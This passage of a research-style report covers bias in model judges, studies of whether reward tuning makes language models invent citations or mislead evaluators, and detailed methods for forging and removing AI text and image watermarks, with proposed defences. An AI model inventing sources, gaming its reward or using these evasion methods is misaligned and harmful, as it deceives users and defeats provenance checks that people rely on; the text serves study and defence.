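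A bare claim of expertise can also sway a model judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that model judges preferred answers labelled "expert" to those labelled "human", and "human" to "LLM". A chatbot that claims to hold a licence is in effect labelling its own answers "expert". The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so a developer would not discover the bias by reading them. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels between two texts shifted a Gemini model's verdicts by 22 percentage points on one dataset.

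### Whether these preferences make models fabricate

A judge's preference for citations doesn't prove that tuning causes models to invent them. Proving this requires comparing models before and after tuning, or models tuned with different rewards.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small models before and after tuning. People had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long passage was right. Tuning with a reward model that imitated human judgements barely improved the answers, but people accepted 65% of the wrong ones, up from 41%. On a programming task, where tuning rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. The evaluators' feedback suggests that the tuned model sometimes invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage. These results are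 good evidence that tuning can make wrong answers more convincing, but the team did not count false references.

Naboulsi (2026) measured how often models invent citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Naboulsi took three open model families at successive stages of tuning and asked each version 900 questions on law, medicine and academic research. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance of a false citation rose from 4.8% before tuning to 56.7% after, partly because the untuned models seldom cited anything.

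Most of this increase came before any judge compared answers. The odds of a false citation rose tenfold during supervised tuning, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then brought them to 17 times the original level, and the final stage added nothing. Judges could still have influenced the first stage indirectly if developers chose the examples for their scholarly look or took them from a model that had already gone through preference tuning.

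The wording of the request also mattered. When Naboulsi asked the tuned models for at least two citations, the share of answers with a false citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%. Reward hacking could explain this, but so could instruction following, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply two citations even when it can't produce real ones.

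Naboulsi also built a crude judge that considered only the number of citations and how plausible their format, authors and venues looked. It scored the tuned model's answer above the untuned one's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, 856 of 904 pairs were ties. The judge was therefore rewarding quantity, as in the example of one point per citation. But no developer is known to have used this judge, and Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. A direct test would tune two copies of one model, rewarding unchecked citations in only one, and count the false citations each produced.

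### Rewards for verified sources

Developers can instead reward citations only when they support the claim. *Chaining the Evidence*, a 2026 paper on search agents, describes a reward for supporting each step of an answer with a correct citation. The agent receives this reward only if its final answer is right. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a model compares each claim with text from the cited source. This comparison determines 60% of the citation reward and the structure of the citations determines the rest, so well-formatted citations that support nothing could still earn up to 0.4 points out of 1.

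The grading instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* also describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to the source text. This standard can encourage copying. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave models passages and rewarded them for the share of their sentences that the passages supported. One model's score rose from 87 to 99, but the share of copied text rose from 39% to 73%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and became less likely to contain the correct answer. When the team added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 65% of the questions.

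The team then gave credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that went beyond restating the question and that the passages supported. Across four models and five question sets, this cut the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves by a median of 38%. The number of supported ones rose by 46%. Training against sources can therefore reduce unsupported claims, at least when the model is given the sources and doesn't have to find them. But two models used as judges rated the improved answers only about as highly as the original model's, so preference tuning with those judges would have done little to select for the improvement.

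To catch invented sources, a grader has to search for them. Naboulsi used a grader that searched the web and opened pages, but only to measure false citations, not to train a model. In a sample of 50 citations, database searches alone matched a human's labels 46% of the time, and adding the grader raised this to 96%. That sample was easy, since calling every citation real would have matched 88% of the labels. In a harder sample of 150, the system caught 57 of 73 false citations. Some publishers' sites blocked the grader. Partway through the study, the share of citations it called false rose from 37% to 49%, and Naboulsi could not establish why.

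Mistakes like these matter if the grader's verdicts become a reward. Suppose it detects a false citation with probability *d* and wrongly rejects a true one with probability *f*. The expected rewards in the earlier example become

false citation: 1 − qd(1 + k)

true citation: 1 − qf(1 + k)

Training rewards true citations but not false ones only if *q*(1 + *k*) lies between 1/*d* and 1/*f*. Below that range, inventing a source still raises the model's score, and above it, the model would score better by citing nothing. If *d* is 78%, as in Naboulsi's harder sample, and *f* is assumed to be 20%, the range is about 1.3 to 5. A developer who checked every citation could then set the penalty anywhere from about 0.3 to 4 points, while one who checked a tenth of them would need a penalty of about 12 to 49 points.

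## How language models copy hidden text watermarks

A language model can learn a hidden watermark from marked text, much as it learns the format of a reference, even though nobody rewards it for reproducing the watermark, which neither readers nor reward models can detect. An outsider who collects enough marked text can also forge the watermark on purpose, and both kinds of copying can lead to false attribution.

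### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the design that most later research has attacked. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and converts the scores into probabilities for drawing the next token. Before that conversion, the watermarking program combines a secret key with the preceding token, or the last few, to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's weight in the draw by e^δ.

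With δ = 2, the multiplier is 7.4. If two words suit a sentence equally well and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. If one word is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the boost hardly matters. A red "Obama" with a probability of 99.9% before the boost would still have at least 99.3% afterwards. The watermark is therefore easier to embed in ordinary prose than in quotations, formulas and much computer code.

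The detector needs only the key, not the model, to count the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens, *g* of them green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, then

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, chance produces about 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of 7.07, so 140 green tokens give a z of 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should pass only about 3 times in 100,000. Their marked texts of 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green ones, a z of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

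### How much of the rule a copier needs

A forger whose text has only 130 green tokens out of 200 scores 4.2 and still passes. The threshold is less than halfway from chance to the genuine average, so a forger needs only about half as many green tokens above chance as the real generator produces.

Suppose a copier knows the green list at a share *k* of the positions, always picks a green word there, and chooses blindly everywhere else. With γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens is (1 + *k*)*T*/2, and the formula for z reduces to

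z ≈ k√T

In a 200-token text, a copier who knows 30% of the rule gets 60 green tokens from that knowledge and about 70 of the other 140 by chance. Because the number gained by chance varies, about 60% of such texts would pass. If the copier knew 40% of the rule, about 98% would pass.

| Length of text in tokens | Share of the rule needed to average a z of 4 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 40% |
| 200 | 28% |
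| 500 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 3,000 | 7% |

Longer texts make the detector more reliable against accidental matches but also make forgery easier. A provider could set a higher threshold for long texts. A genuine text of 1,000 tokens would score about 19, so a threshold of 10 would accept nearly all genuine texts of that length, and a copier would need to know 32% of the rule to pass. But the detector would then miss more texts that mix the model's words with someone else's.

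### SynthID for text

Google DeepMind published SynthID for text in 2024 and tested it on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's Claude model now uses a version of it, according to the company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). SynthID changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between suitable words, rather than boosting a list of words.

The model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities and compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. In each round, every candidate gets a score of 0 or 1 based on the key and the preceding tokens. The higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The winner of a pair has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time if the two candidates are different tokens, but only half the time if they are the same. Winners therefore tend to score above average wherever the model had more than one plausible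 next token, and a detector with the key can measure the difference.

Researchers call some text watermarks distortion-free because, averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps its original probability. Anthropic compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence. But for any single key, the same few preceding words always make the same next words more likely, and another language model can learn that pattern.

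Text watermarks have spread quickly since the summer of 2026, when European Union rules on marking AI output took effect. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that OpenAI's watermarking mainly covered images and audio. On 5 October, OpenAI announced text watermarking for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, according to Timewell (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermark for all the company's current models, but only selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, can use the detector.

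### Training on marked text

A model can pick up a watermark from its training data without anyone intending it. In watermarked text, words from a "green" list appear more often than chance would predict, and a secret key and the preceding words determine which words are on the list. A model trained on this text doesn't have the key, but its probabilities shift towards the green words that follow sequences common in its training data. Researchers call this effect radioactivity.

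*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that models trained on watermarked text learn to produce watermarked text themselves. Watermarks that distort the text less were harder to learn and took more training examples. The learned watermark could be faint. In 200-token slices of harmful replies, the median p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high, was 0.04. The detection threshold, a z-score of 4, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00003.

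According to *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025), Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that even a small share of marked text in the training data can leave a detectable trace. A company can use such traces as evidence of distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the company's outputs to imitate the original. The traces could also lead to false attribution if an honest developer's training data happened to include a lot of marked text. This is probably rare for a single document, because by the formula above, a model that had absorbed 1% of the rule would need to write about 160,000 tokens before its output averaged a z of 4.

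DITTO shows how an attacker can exploit this accidental copying. An and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,000 watermarked texts and compared the scores it gave words before and after training. Averaging the differences over many sentences cancels most of what the model learned about the subject matter and leaves the bias that came from the watermark. The team then amplified that bias and added it to an unmarked model.

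The table shows how often the detector flagged the output of a model with 3 billion parameters that imitated one with 8 billion. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts.

| Watermark and type of text | Unmarked model | After training on marked text | With DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, creative writing | 14% | 65% | 76% |
| Green list, book reports | 9% | 34% | 70% |
| SynthID, creative writing | 6% | 43% | 84% |
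| SynthID, book reports | 9% | 11% | 13% |

The figures for the unmarked model are between 6% and 14% when they should be close to 1%, so the detector was flagging too much ordinary text, and the success rates for the forgeries are probably inflated too. The paper also reports 93% elsewhere for what seems to be the same test as the 76% in the first row.

SynthID resisted forgery on book reports but not on creative writing. Part of the reason may be that book reports leave a model fewer free choices, but the same attack forged the green-list watermark on 70% of them, so there must be another reason too.

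### Estimating the rule from outputs

An outsider can also work out much of the rule by counting words. If a word follows a certain phrase in 3% of a model's marked outputs but in 1% of ordinary text, it is probably green after that phrase. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) automated this comparison and used the resulting scores to steer another model towards probably green words.

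"Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models" attacked several green-list designs, including the one its developers then recommended as the most robust, and succeeded over 80% of the time on average. Collecting the outputs cost less than $50 at OpenAI's January 2024 prices. A later replication used 30,000 outputs of 800 tokens each, or 24 million tokens, which shows how cheap generated text already was. The copier pays only once, since they can reuse the estimated rule for any number of forgeries.

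The copier can also use the rule to remove the watermark. When Jovanović and colleagues steered a paraphrasing program away from words that were probably green, its success at removing the recommended watermark from long texts rose from almost nothing to over 80%. A provider therefore can't accept a risk of forgery in exchange for a mark that is hard to remove, because a copier who has learned the rule can both forge the mark and remove it.

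Copying a watermark is harder because its rule may depend on any of the last few words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* by building a separate table of scores for every combination of preceding positions. Three preceding words give eight tables, and the program chooses the most promising one at each step. The team limited themselves to 10,000 watermarked outputs, fewer than the 2024 method was designed for.

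At a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked texts, the new method forged the green-list watermark in 36% to 48% of texts, compared with 6% to 19% for the older one. It forged SynthID's watermark in only 4% to 13%. Unmarked text scores about 0.5 on average, and genuine SynthID text scored 0.57 to 0.58. The forgeries scored 0.504 to 0.507, so they reproduced less than a tenth of the increase seen in genuine SynthID text.

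These results are hard to reconcile with DITTO's 84% on creative writing. The two teams used different models, texts and methods, and both attacked their own installations of SynthID on small open models, not Gemini or Claude. SynthID seems harder to forge than a simple green list, but DITTO's result is too high to dismiss.

How easily a watermark can be copied may depend greatly on how many preceding tokens its rule uses. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, studied TextSeal, a distortion-free watermark from Meta. A copier who learned from its outputs could forge the watermark in most texts when the rule used two preceding tokens, but in at most 3% when it used three. Anthropic says only that Claude's watermark uses "a few words that come before".

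### A forgery learned from 100 examples

*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer examples: 100 pairs, each containing an unmarked text and a watermarked model's rewrite of it. The researchers trained a small model to paraphrase the unmarked texts, rewarding each word that looked more likely given the marked rewrite than given the original. The reward was larger where several words would have fitted, because a watermark has most influence there. A second reward was for preserving the meaning. The attack used no key, detector or description of the watermark.

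A forgery counted as a success only if the detector flagged it and its meaning stayed close to the original. On PF-Watermark, a distortion-free design, a model with 4 billion parameters succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 6% for a distillation attack using 10,000 examples. The gap was much smaller for most of the other watermarks the team tested.

| Watermark | RLSpoofer, 100 pairs | Best of three older methods, 7,000 to 10,000 examples |
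|---|---|---|
| PF-Watermark | 62.0% | 6.0% |
| KGW (Kirchenbauer's green list) | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| EWD | 56.5% | 56.0% |
| Unigram | 54.8% | 28.0% |
| SWEET | 52.3% | 43.3% |
| PMark | 36.3% | 21.5% |

Against KGW and EWD, the new attack needed fewer examples but was barely more successful. The result for PF-Watermark is also fragile. The attack succeeded 21% of the time with 50 pairs, about 61% with 100 and 25% with 200. More data should not normally make an attack less successful, and Huang and colleagues can only suggest that the watermark's signal becomes harder to capture in a larger set.

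A model trained to forge SWEET also passed the PF-Watermark detector 47% of the time, while one trained on PF-Watermark almost never passed SWEET's. This raises doubts about what the first model had learned, because knowing one secret rule should not help with an unrelated one. The test versions may have shared a key, or the PF-Watermark detector may respond to something besides its own watermark.

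The study did not test SynthID, and none of the six watermarks it did test is known to be used in a major chatbot. Milis and colleagues say that the methods in commercial use are distortion-free. PF-Watermark and PMark are also distortion-free, so their results are the most relevant to current products, but one result is the highest in the table and the other is the lowest. The study gives providers a good reason to run the same test on their own watermarks, but it doesn't show that anyone can forge Claude's or Gemini's.

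### Editing a genuine text

The simplest forgery, which researchers call piggybacking, requires no knowledge of the rule. Someone takes a text that a model wrote and changes a few words, such as a name, a dosage or a "not".

Replacing five words can turn a denial into a confession but lowers z only modestly. A marked text of 200 tokens has 159.5 green ones on average. If the split depends on one preceding token, replacing a token can change its own colour and the colour of the next. Five replacements can therefore turn at most ten green tokens red, which lowers z from 8.4 to 7.0. If the split depends on three preceding tokens, five replacements can turn at most 20 green tokens red, and z is still 5.6.

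An edited text of this kind is mostly genuine output, so it is correct to attribute most of the words to the model. The reader's mistake is to conclude that the model also made the altered claim. Readers can make the same mistake with unedited text. If a person writes a false accusation in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the English version will have a genuine watermark, because Claude chose every word. Anthropic warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", and that the content may have changed after Claude processed it.

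### Traces of a forged watermark

A forger who has learned only part of the rule distributes green tokens unevenly. In the earlier example of a forged text with 130 green tokens, all 60 tokens at the known positions are green, but only 70 of the other 140 are. A genuine text with the same total, perhaps because someone had edited it, would have the same z score, but about 65% of the tokens in each group would be green.

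The provider doesn't know which word sequences a forger has studied, but common ones are the most likely. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether green tokens occurred disproportionately in common sequences. Token colours in genuine text also depend on how common a sequence is, because common sequences often leave only one sensible next word. To correct for this, the team had the provider's own model continue the opening words of the suspect text and compared the result with the suspect text.

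Their test worked against both learning methods described above, distillation and estimating the rule by counting. With false accusations held to about 1%, it had the following success on texts that had already fooled the ordinary detector.

| Length of suspect text in tokens | Forgeries caught |
|---|---|
| 500 | 16% to 62% |
| 1,000 | 37% to 93% |
| 2,000 | 73% to 100% |
| 3,000 | 91% to 100% |

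The ranges cover different attacks and different numbers of preceding tokens. A text of 3,000 tokens is well over 2,000 words, far longer than a fake statement or a social media post. A provider could instead combine several texts from one source, such as an account that posts every day, but a single short forgery would usually go undetected.

The test also predates DITTO and RLSpoofer. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who learned the rule adaptively might avoid these traces. Piggybacking leaves none, because the remaining green words come from the real generator. Someone with a stolen key could also produce text that is almost impossible to tell from genuine output.

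### More keys and public detectors

Another defence is to make the rule harder to learn. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested choosing one of several keys at random for each reply, and arranging the lists so that every word is green under half of the keys. Someone who counts words over many replies would then find that the watermark favours no word overall. The detector has to try every key, which makes false alarms more likely. With ten keys, keeping the false alarm rate the same means raising the threshold only from 4 to about 4.5, or from 129 green tokens to 132 in a text of 200.

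A detector that anyone can use poses a different risk, because a forger can submit drafts and keep the ones that score well. Milis and colleagues found that their forgeries succeeded at most 0.4% of the time without a detector, and at most 1.1% with one that returned only yes or no. With a detector that returned the score of every token, success reached 79% against a green-list watermark.

Reporting one p-value for the whole text is nearly as dangerous as revealing every word's score, because a forger can change a word, submit the text again and infer the word's score from the change in the p-value. A company that opens its detector to the public would therefore do better to report only whether it found a watermark, and to limit how many texts each user may check.

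The team also proposed a compromise in which the generator uses one key for about half of the tokens and a second, private key for the rest, and the provider publishes a detector for the first key only. A forger who relies on that detector raises the public score but not the private one. The provider can check both scores, and a large gap between them suggests tampering.

The provider's two-key check works well against a careless forger. But a forger who stopped before the gap became obvious got past the public detector almost every time by editing a fifth of the words, and the two-key check missed 45% of those forgeries. When the forger rephrased the whole text instead, at most 6% got past both checks. These results are close to a worst case because they assume that the public detector reveals every token's score.

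### Surviving edits or rejecting altered text

Providers want a watermark to survive ordinary editing, such as a corrected typo or a shortened sentence. But a detector that counts green words can't distinguish a harmless edit from one that reverses the meaning. A forger can therefore change as many words as an honest editor can, and the detector will still find the watermark.

The number of preceding tokens in the rule affects both problems. A token keeps its colour only if nobody has changed it or any of the *h* tokens that determine its list. If an editor replaces a random share *e* of the tokens, the expected score falls to

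z after editing ≈ z before × (1 − e)^(h + 1)

The table applies this to the average marked text of 200 tokens, which starts at 8.4. The last column assumes a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Preceding tokens in the rule (*h*) | Share of tokens an editor can replace before z falls to 4 | Separate word lists a copier might have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 50,000 |
| 2 | 22% | 2.5 billion |
| 3 | 17% | 125 trillion |
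| 5 | 12% | about 3 × 10²³ |

A model that copies the watermark doesn't have to learn most of those lists, since few of the possible combinations occur in real text. Still, a longer context makes the rule harder to learn and the watermark easier to lose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended two or three preceding tokens for the simple design.

They also described a way to reduce the conflict. The rule looks at several preceding tokens but determines the list from only one of them, which varies from step to step, and the candidate word. One edit then disturbs about one other token on average. Jovanović and colleagues forged a later version of this design, which is the recommended watermark. Using a single earlier token limits the damage from edits, but it also leaves a copier with fewer combinations to learn.

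Even with the longest context in the table, someone could replace 24 of the 200 tokens, which is plenty for piggybacking. A detector can reject altered text only if changing any word breaks the watermark.

Some researchers have hidden a digital signature in the wording of generated text. In the basic version, the provider signs one stretch of text with its private key and encodes the signature in the words that follow. To encode each bit, the generator tries different continuations until it finds one that a public formula converts to the required 0 or 1. Anyone with the public key can read the bits back and check them against the signed stretch, but only the provider can sign new text.

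Editing easily breaks a signature hidden in text. If the signature and the text it covers take up 300 words, and an editor changes each word with a probability of 1%, the whole passage survives intact about 5% of the time. Text that allows few choices of wording, such as a list of facts, may not have room for the signature's bits. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic design yet combines resistance to editing, speed and public checking, which is why they settled for two keys.

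A provider could repeat the signature throughout a long text, so that at least one signed passage would probably survive. The detector would then have to show readers exactly which words each signature covers. If it approved the whole document because one passage was intact, a forger could keep that passage and write whatever they liked around it.

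## How hidden image watermarks are forged

Hidden image watermarks share a weakness with the green-word watermarks in text. The detector has to tolerate ordinary changes, such as compression and cropping, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. Some designs also allow a forgery with no close counterpart in text, in which someone with a single marked picture transfers its mark to an unrelated photograph.

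Developers hide marks in images mainly by slightly changing the pixels of a finished picture or by writing the mark into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, point out that a pixel change small enough to be invisible easily disappears when a diffusion model redraws the picture. A mark in the starting noise is more likely to survive because it affects larger features, such as the details of objects and their exact arrangement.

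To read a mark in the noise, the detector runs generation approximately in reverse, from the picture back to the starting noise. This is possible with a common type of sampler that always produces the same picture from the same noise and prompt, and the detector doesn't need the prompt. The estimate of the noise is less accurate if someone has compressed the picture or if the detector uses a different model from the one that made it, but a detector with the key can usually still find the mark.

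### Averaging marked pictures

If a watermark adds the same pattern to every picture, a forger can recover the pattern without the key:

average of marked pictures − average of unmarked pictures ≈ pattern

Suppose the brightness of a pixel varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 60 levels out of 255, and the watermark shifts it by 2. Nobody could see that shift in one picture. But the average of 5,000 pictures varies by only 60/√5,000 = 0.85 levels, and the difference between an average of 5,000 marked pictures and one of 5,000 unmarked pictures varies by 1.2, so a forger who compared them would get the direction of the shift right at about 95% of pixels. The forger can then add the recovered pattern to a clean photograph to forge the mark, or subtract it from a marked one to remove it.

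Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, tested ten image watermarks by averaging watermarked images to extract a shared pattern, then adding that pattern to clean ones. The method worked even on Tree-Ring, which puts a ring-shaped pattern into the frequencies of the starting noise. The team found that the ring left a faint ripple, much the same in every image, although in principle it should blend into the picture's content. Tree-Ring's detector misidentified clean pictures as watermarked when the ripple was added. When the team averaged 500 or more images, the forgeries' scores were so close to those of genuine outputs that no threshold could separate them.

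Watermarks that adapt to each picture resisted averaging, but they are not a complete defence. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* describes forging a pixel watermark from a single marked image. Yang and colleagues also suggest using several patterns. Removal worked much less well when the forger's collection mixed three patterns, but this defence does not stop a forger who needs only one picture.

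### Moving the noise to another picture

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, showed that a forger needs only one marked picture to copy a watermark embedded in the starting noise. The forger runs a publicly available model in reverse on the picture to estimate its starting noise. The forger can then generate a new picture from that noise with a different prompt, or *imprint* the mark on an existing photograph by adjusting the photograph until reversal gives roughly the same noise. In the paper's example, a user, Alice, asks a service for a picture of a diving cat, and a forger copies its mark onto a photograph of the moon landing. The service's detector then reports that Alice generated the photograph.

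These forgeries don't require the key, because anyone can recover the noise, and the detector uses the key only to determine what to look for in it.

The forger in these experiments always used Stable Diffusion 2.1, regardless of which model had made the watermarked image. The table shows the share of photographs imprinted with a forged watermark that passed as watermarked after the longest runs.

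| Model that made the marked picture | Gaussian Shading | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 84% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 23% |

Gaussian Shading, which hides a user's code in the noise, resisted forgery less well than Tree-Ring, even though its detection threshold allowed only one false alarm in a million, compared with one in a hundred for Tree-Ring. Its detector also identified the intended victim among 100,000 users as often as it found the mark. Averaging 5,000 pictures never forged Gaussian Shading, although Yang and colleagues had removed it that way.

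Imprinting visibly degraded the photographs, changing their pixels by around 25 brightness levels out of 255, although the team could protect faces and lettering. A person comparing the two versions would notice the changes, but an automatic detector checks only the noise. None of these experiments tested SynthID.

A rough copy of the noise is enough to forge the watermark because the noise contains so many numbers. Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts from 16,384 of them for a standard picture. Suppose a detector compares their signs, positive or negative, with a known pattern. An unrelated picture would match about 8,192 signs by chance, with a standard deviation of 64. A threshold with one false alarm in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations higher, at roughly 8,496 matches, so a forger would need to get only 52% of the signs right. Real detectors usually require more matches because they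 must also decode a message that isn't known in advance.

A stricter threshold doesn't help much. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemBind* that compression and forgery both appear to the detector as errors in the recovered noise, so a watermark that tolerates more of one also tolerates more of the other.

### Why an undetectable watermark can still be forged

Cryptographers call a watermark *undetectable* if nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. The key holder detects the mark as usual. To make this precise, let a program *A* request many pictures, with prompts of its choice, and answer 1 if it thinks they are marked. The watermark is undetectable if the difference

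|P(A answers 1 | marked) − P(A answers 1 | unmarked)|

is negligible for every *A* that runs in a feasible time.

Two watermarks for diffusion models, PRC and Gaussian Shading++ (GS++), meet this definition under standard cryptographic assumptions. Each number in the starting noise has a sign and a magnitude, which are independent in ordinary noise. Both watermarks use the key to choose signs that look like fresh coin tosses for every picture and leave the magnitudes random, so averaging pictures reveals no pattern. The original Gaussian Shading reuses its pattern, so it has the guarantee only for a single picture.

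A forger can copy the mark without detecting it, because reversing a picture copies the signs of the noise values that carry it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the PRC and GS++ detectors accepted 92% to 97% of forgeries generated from stolen noise with the owner's model, and 98% to 100% of imprinted forgeries.

A digital signature resists this kind of copying because the signer computes it from the file. The signs in PRC and GS++ don't depend on what the picture shows. Hiding a signature in them wouldn't help if it covered only the hidden message, because a forger who copies the noise copies both the message and its signature.

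Undetectability may also be weaker in practice than in theory. Wang and colleagues cite recent cryptanalysis that found weaknesses at practical settings in the version of PRC they used.

### Tying the mark to the content

SemBind makes the mark depend on what the picture shows. The service first generates a draft from the user's prompt, and a private neural network turns the draft into a code that is nearly the same for pictures from one prompt and unrelated for pictures from different prompts. The service uses the code to flip some signs in the marked noise, then generates the final picture. The detector recomputes the code from the picture it receives and undoes the flips. If a forger has moved the noise to a picture of something else, the code is wrong and many signs stay scrambled.

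SemBind has a setting for the share of positions its code can affect, which Wang and colleagues set to one half in their tests. Codes for unrelated pictures disagree on about half their bits, so a forgery would have only about a quarter of its signs wrong, apart from errors in reversal. The error correction used to recover watermarks from compressed pictures can often repair that much damage, which is probably why SemBind still accepted up to 55.0% of imprinted forgeries. A larger share would stop more forgeries but would also reject more genuine pictures after ordinary editing.

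The forgeries that SemBind does reject appear to have no watermark, like most photographs, so the company whose mark someone is forging never finds out about them.

### How Tripwire-WM works

Wang and colleagues published an alternative, Tripwire-WM, in November 2026. PRC or GS++ sets the signs, and Tripwire-WM records the picture's content in the magnitudes, which those watermarks don't use.

The service gives each picture a unique number and hides it in the signs. It computes a list of reference magnitudes from the number and the secret key, then generates a draft picture. A private *hashing network*, trained to give similar bits to pictures from the same prompt, summarises the draft in 128 bits. The service writes those bits into the magnitudes and generates the picture the user receives.

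To write a 0, the service keeps the reference magnitude *a*. To write a 1, it replaces *a* with its mirror image,

Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

where *F*(*a*) is the share of magnitudes smaller than *a*. A magnitude at the 10th percentile (0.13) moves to the 90th (1.64), and the other way round. Because the swap is symmetrical, the list as a whole keeps exactly the distribution of ordinary noise. The service also scrambles the bits with a random pad derived from the key, so that they don't depend on the magnitudes they alter. The team proves that Tripwire-WM is undetectable if the pad's generator is secure and the mark in the signs is undetectable.

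Reversal recovers magnitudes much less accurately than signs, so the service uses an error-correcting code to spread the 128 bits over all 16,384 positions. The decoder almost always recovers the correct bits or reports failure, and it returns wrong bits less than once in two million attempts.

A forger who copies the noise also copies the magnitudes. In the moon-landing example, the hidden bits would still describe a diving cat. The detector compares these bits with the picture and returns one of four verdicts.

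| Verdict | What the detector found | Accepts the picture? | Alerts the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | The mark, and a matching description | Yes | No |
| Unwatermarked | No mark | No | No |
| Unverified | The mark, but a description too damaged to read | No | No |
| Forged | The mark with a description of something else, or signs that someone replaced the magnitudes | No | Yes |

An alert also includes the number hidden in the signs, which identifies the picture that the forger started from.

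A forger who knows the design could scramble the magnitudes to try to get a verdict of "unverified", which raises no alert. The detector therefore checks for traces of the reference magnitudes that remain regardless of which bits the service wrote. In the most successful evasion, 13.6% of forgeries were labeled "unverified", but scrambling never got more forgeries accepted.

### How well it works

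Wang and colleagues generated pictures from captions in MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They gave the forger the owner's model, which makes reversal as accurate as possible.

| Watermark and defence | Genuine pictures accepted | Regenerated forgeries accepted | Imprinted forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC alone | 100.0% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| PRC with SemBind | 100.0% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
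| PRC with Tripwire-WM | 99.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| GS++ alone | 100.0% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| GS++ with SemBind | 99.9% | 46.2% | 55.0% |
| GS++ with Tripwire-WM | 99.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Tripwire-WM detected all the imprinted forgeries and about 94% of the regenerated ones. When genuine pictures were blurred, compressed or similarly altered, it accepted at least 85.5% of them and raised false alarms on at most 1.0%. Its main drawback is that generating a draft doubles the wait for a picture from 3 seconds to 6.

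Each acceptance rate of zero is based on only 100 forgeries, because imprinting is slow, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The comparison may also favor Tripwire-WM, because its developers ran the test and tried SemBind at only one setting.

Tripwire-WM did worse on a collection of Stable Diffusion prompts that differ more from the captions used to train the hashing network. It accepted 10.0% to 13.4% of regenerated forgeries, though still no imprinted ones. It accepted forgeries more often when the new prompt resembled the old one, with acceptance rates of about a quarter for the tenth with the most similar prompts and 4% for the tenth with the least similar.

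Most alerts could still be false if forgery is rare. Suppose a platform checks a million marked pictures and 100 are regenerated forgeries. At the MS-COCO rates for PRC, the detector would flag 94 of the forgeries and about 4,000 genuine pictures. One alert alone would therefore give an owner little reason to accuse anybody, but an owner who keeps copies of its outputs could look up the original and check whether it shows the same thing as the flagged picture.

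Another approach is to look for damage the forger leaves. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that a forger without the owner's system will always distort the noise somewhat, and proposes two measures of that distortion. When Wang and colleagues tried one of them on MS-COCO, it flagged only 20% to 24% of regenerated forgeries made with the owner's model, but at least 96.8% of genuine pictures that had been blurred. The other measure raised few false alarms but missed most forgeries. Tripwire-WM has an advantage here because it compares the picture with a record made at generation instead of judging how unusual the noise looks.

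### What Tripwire-WM has to keep secret

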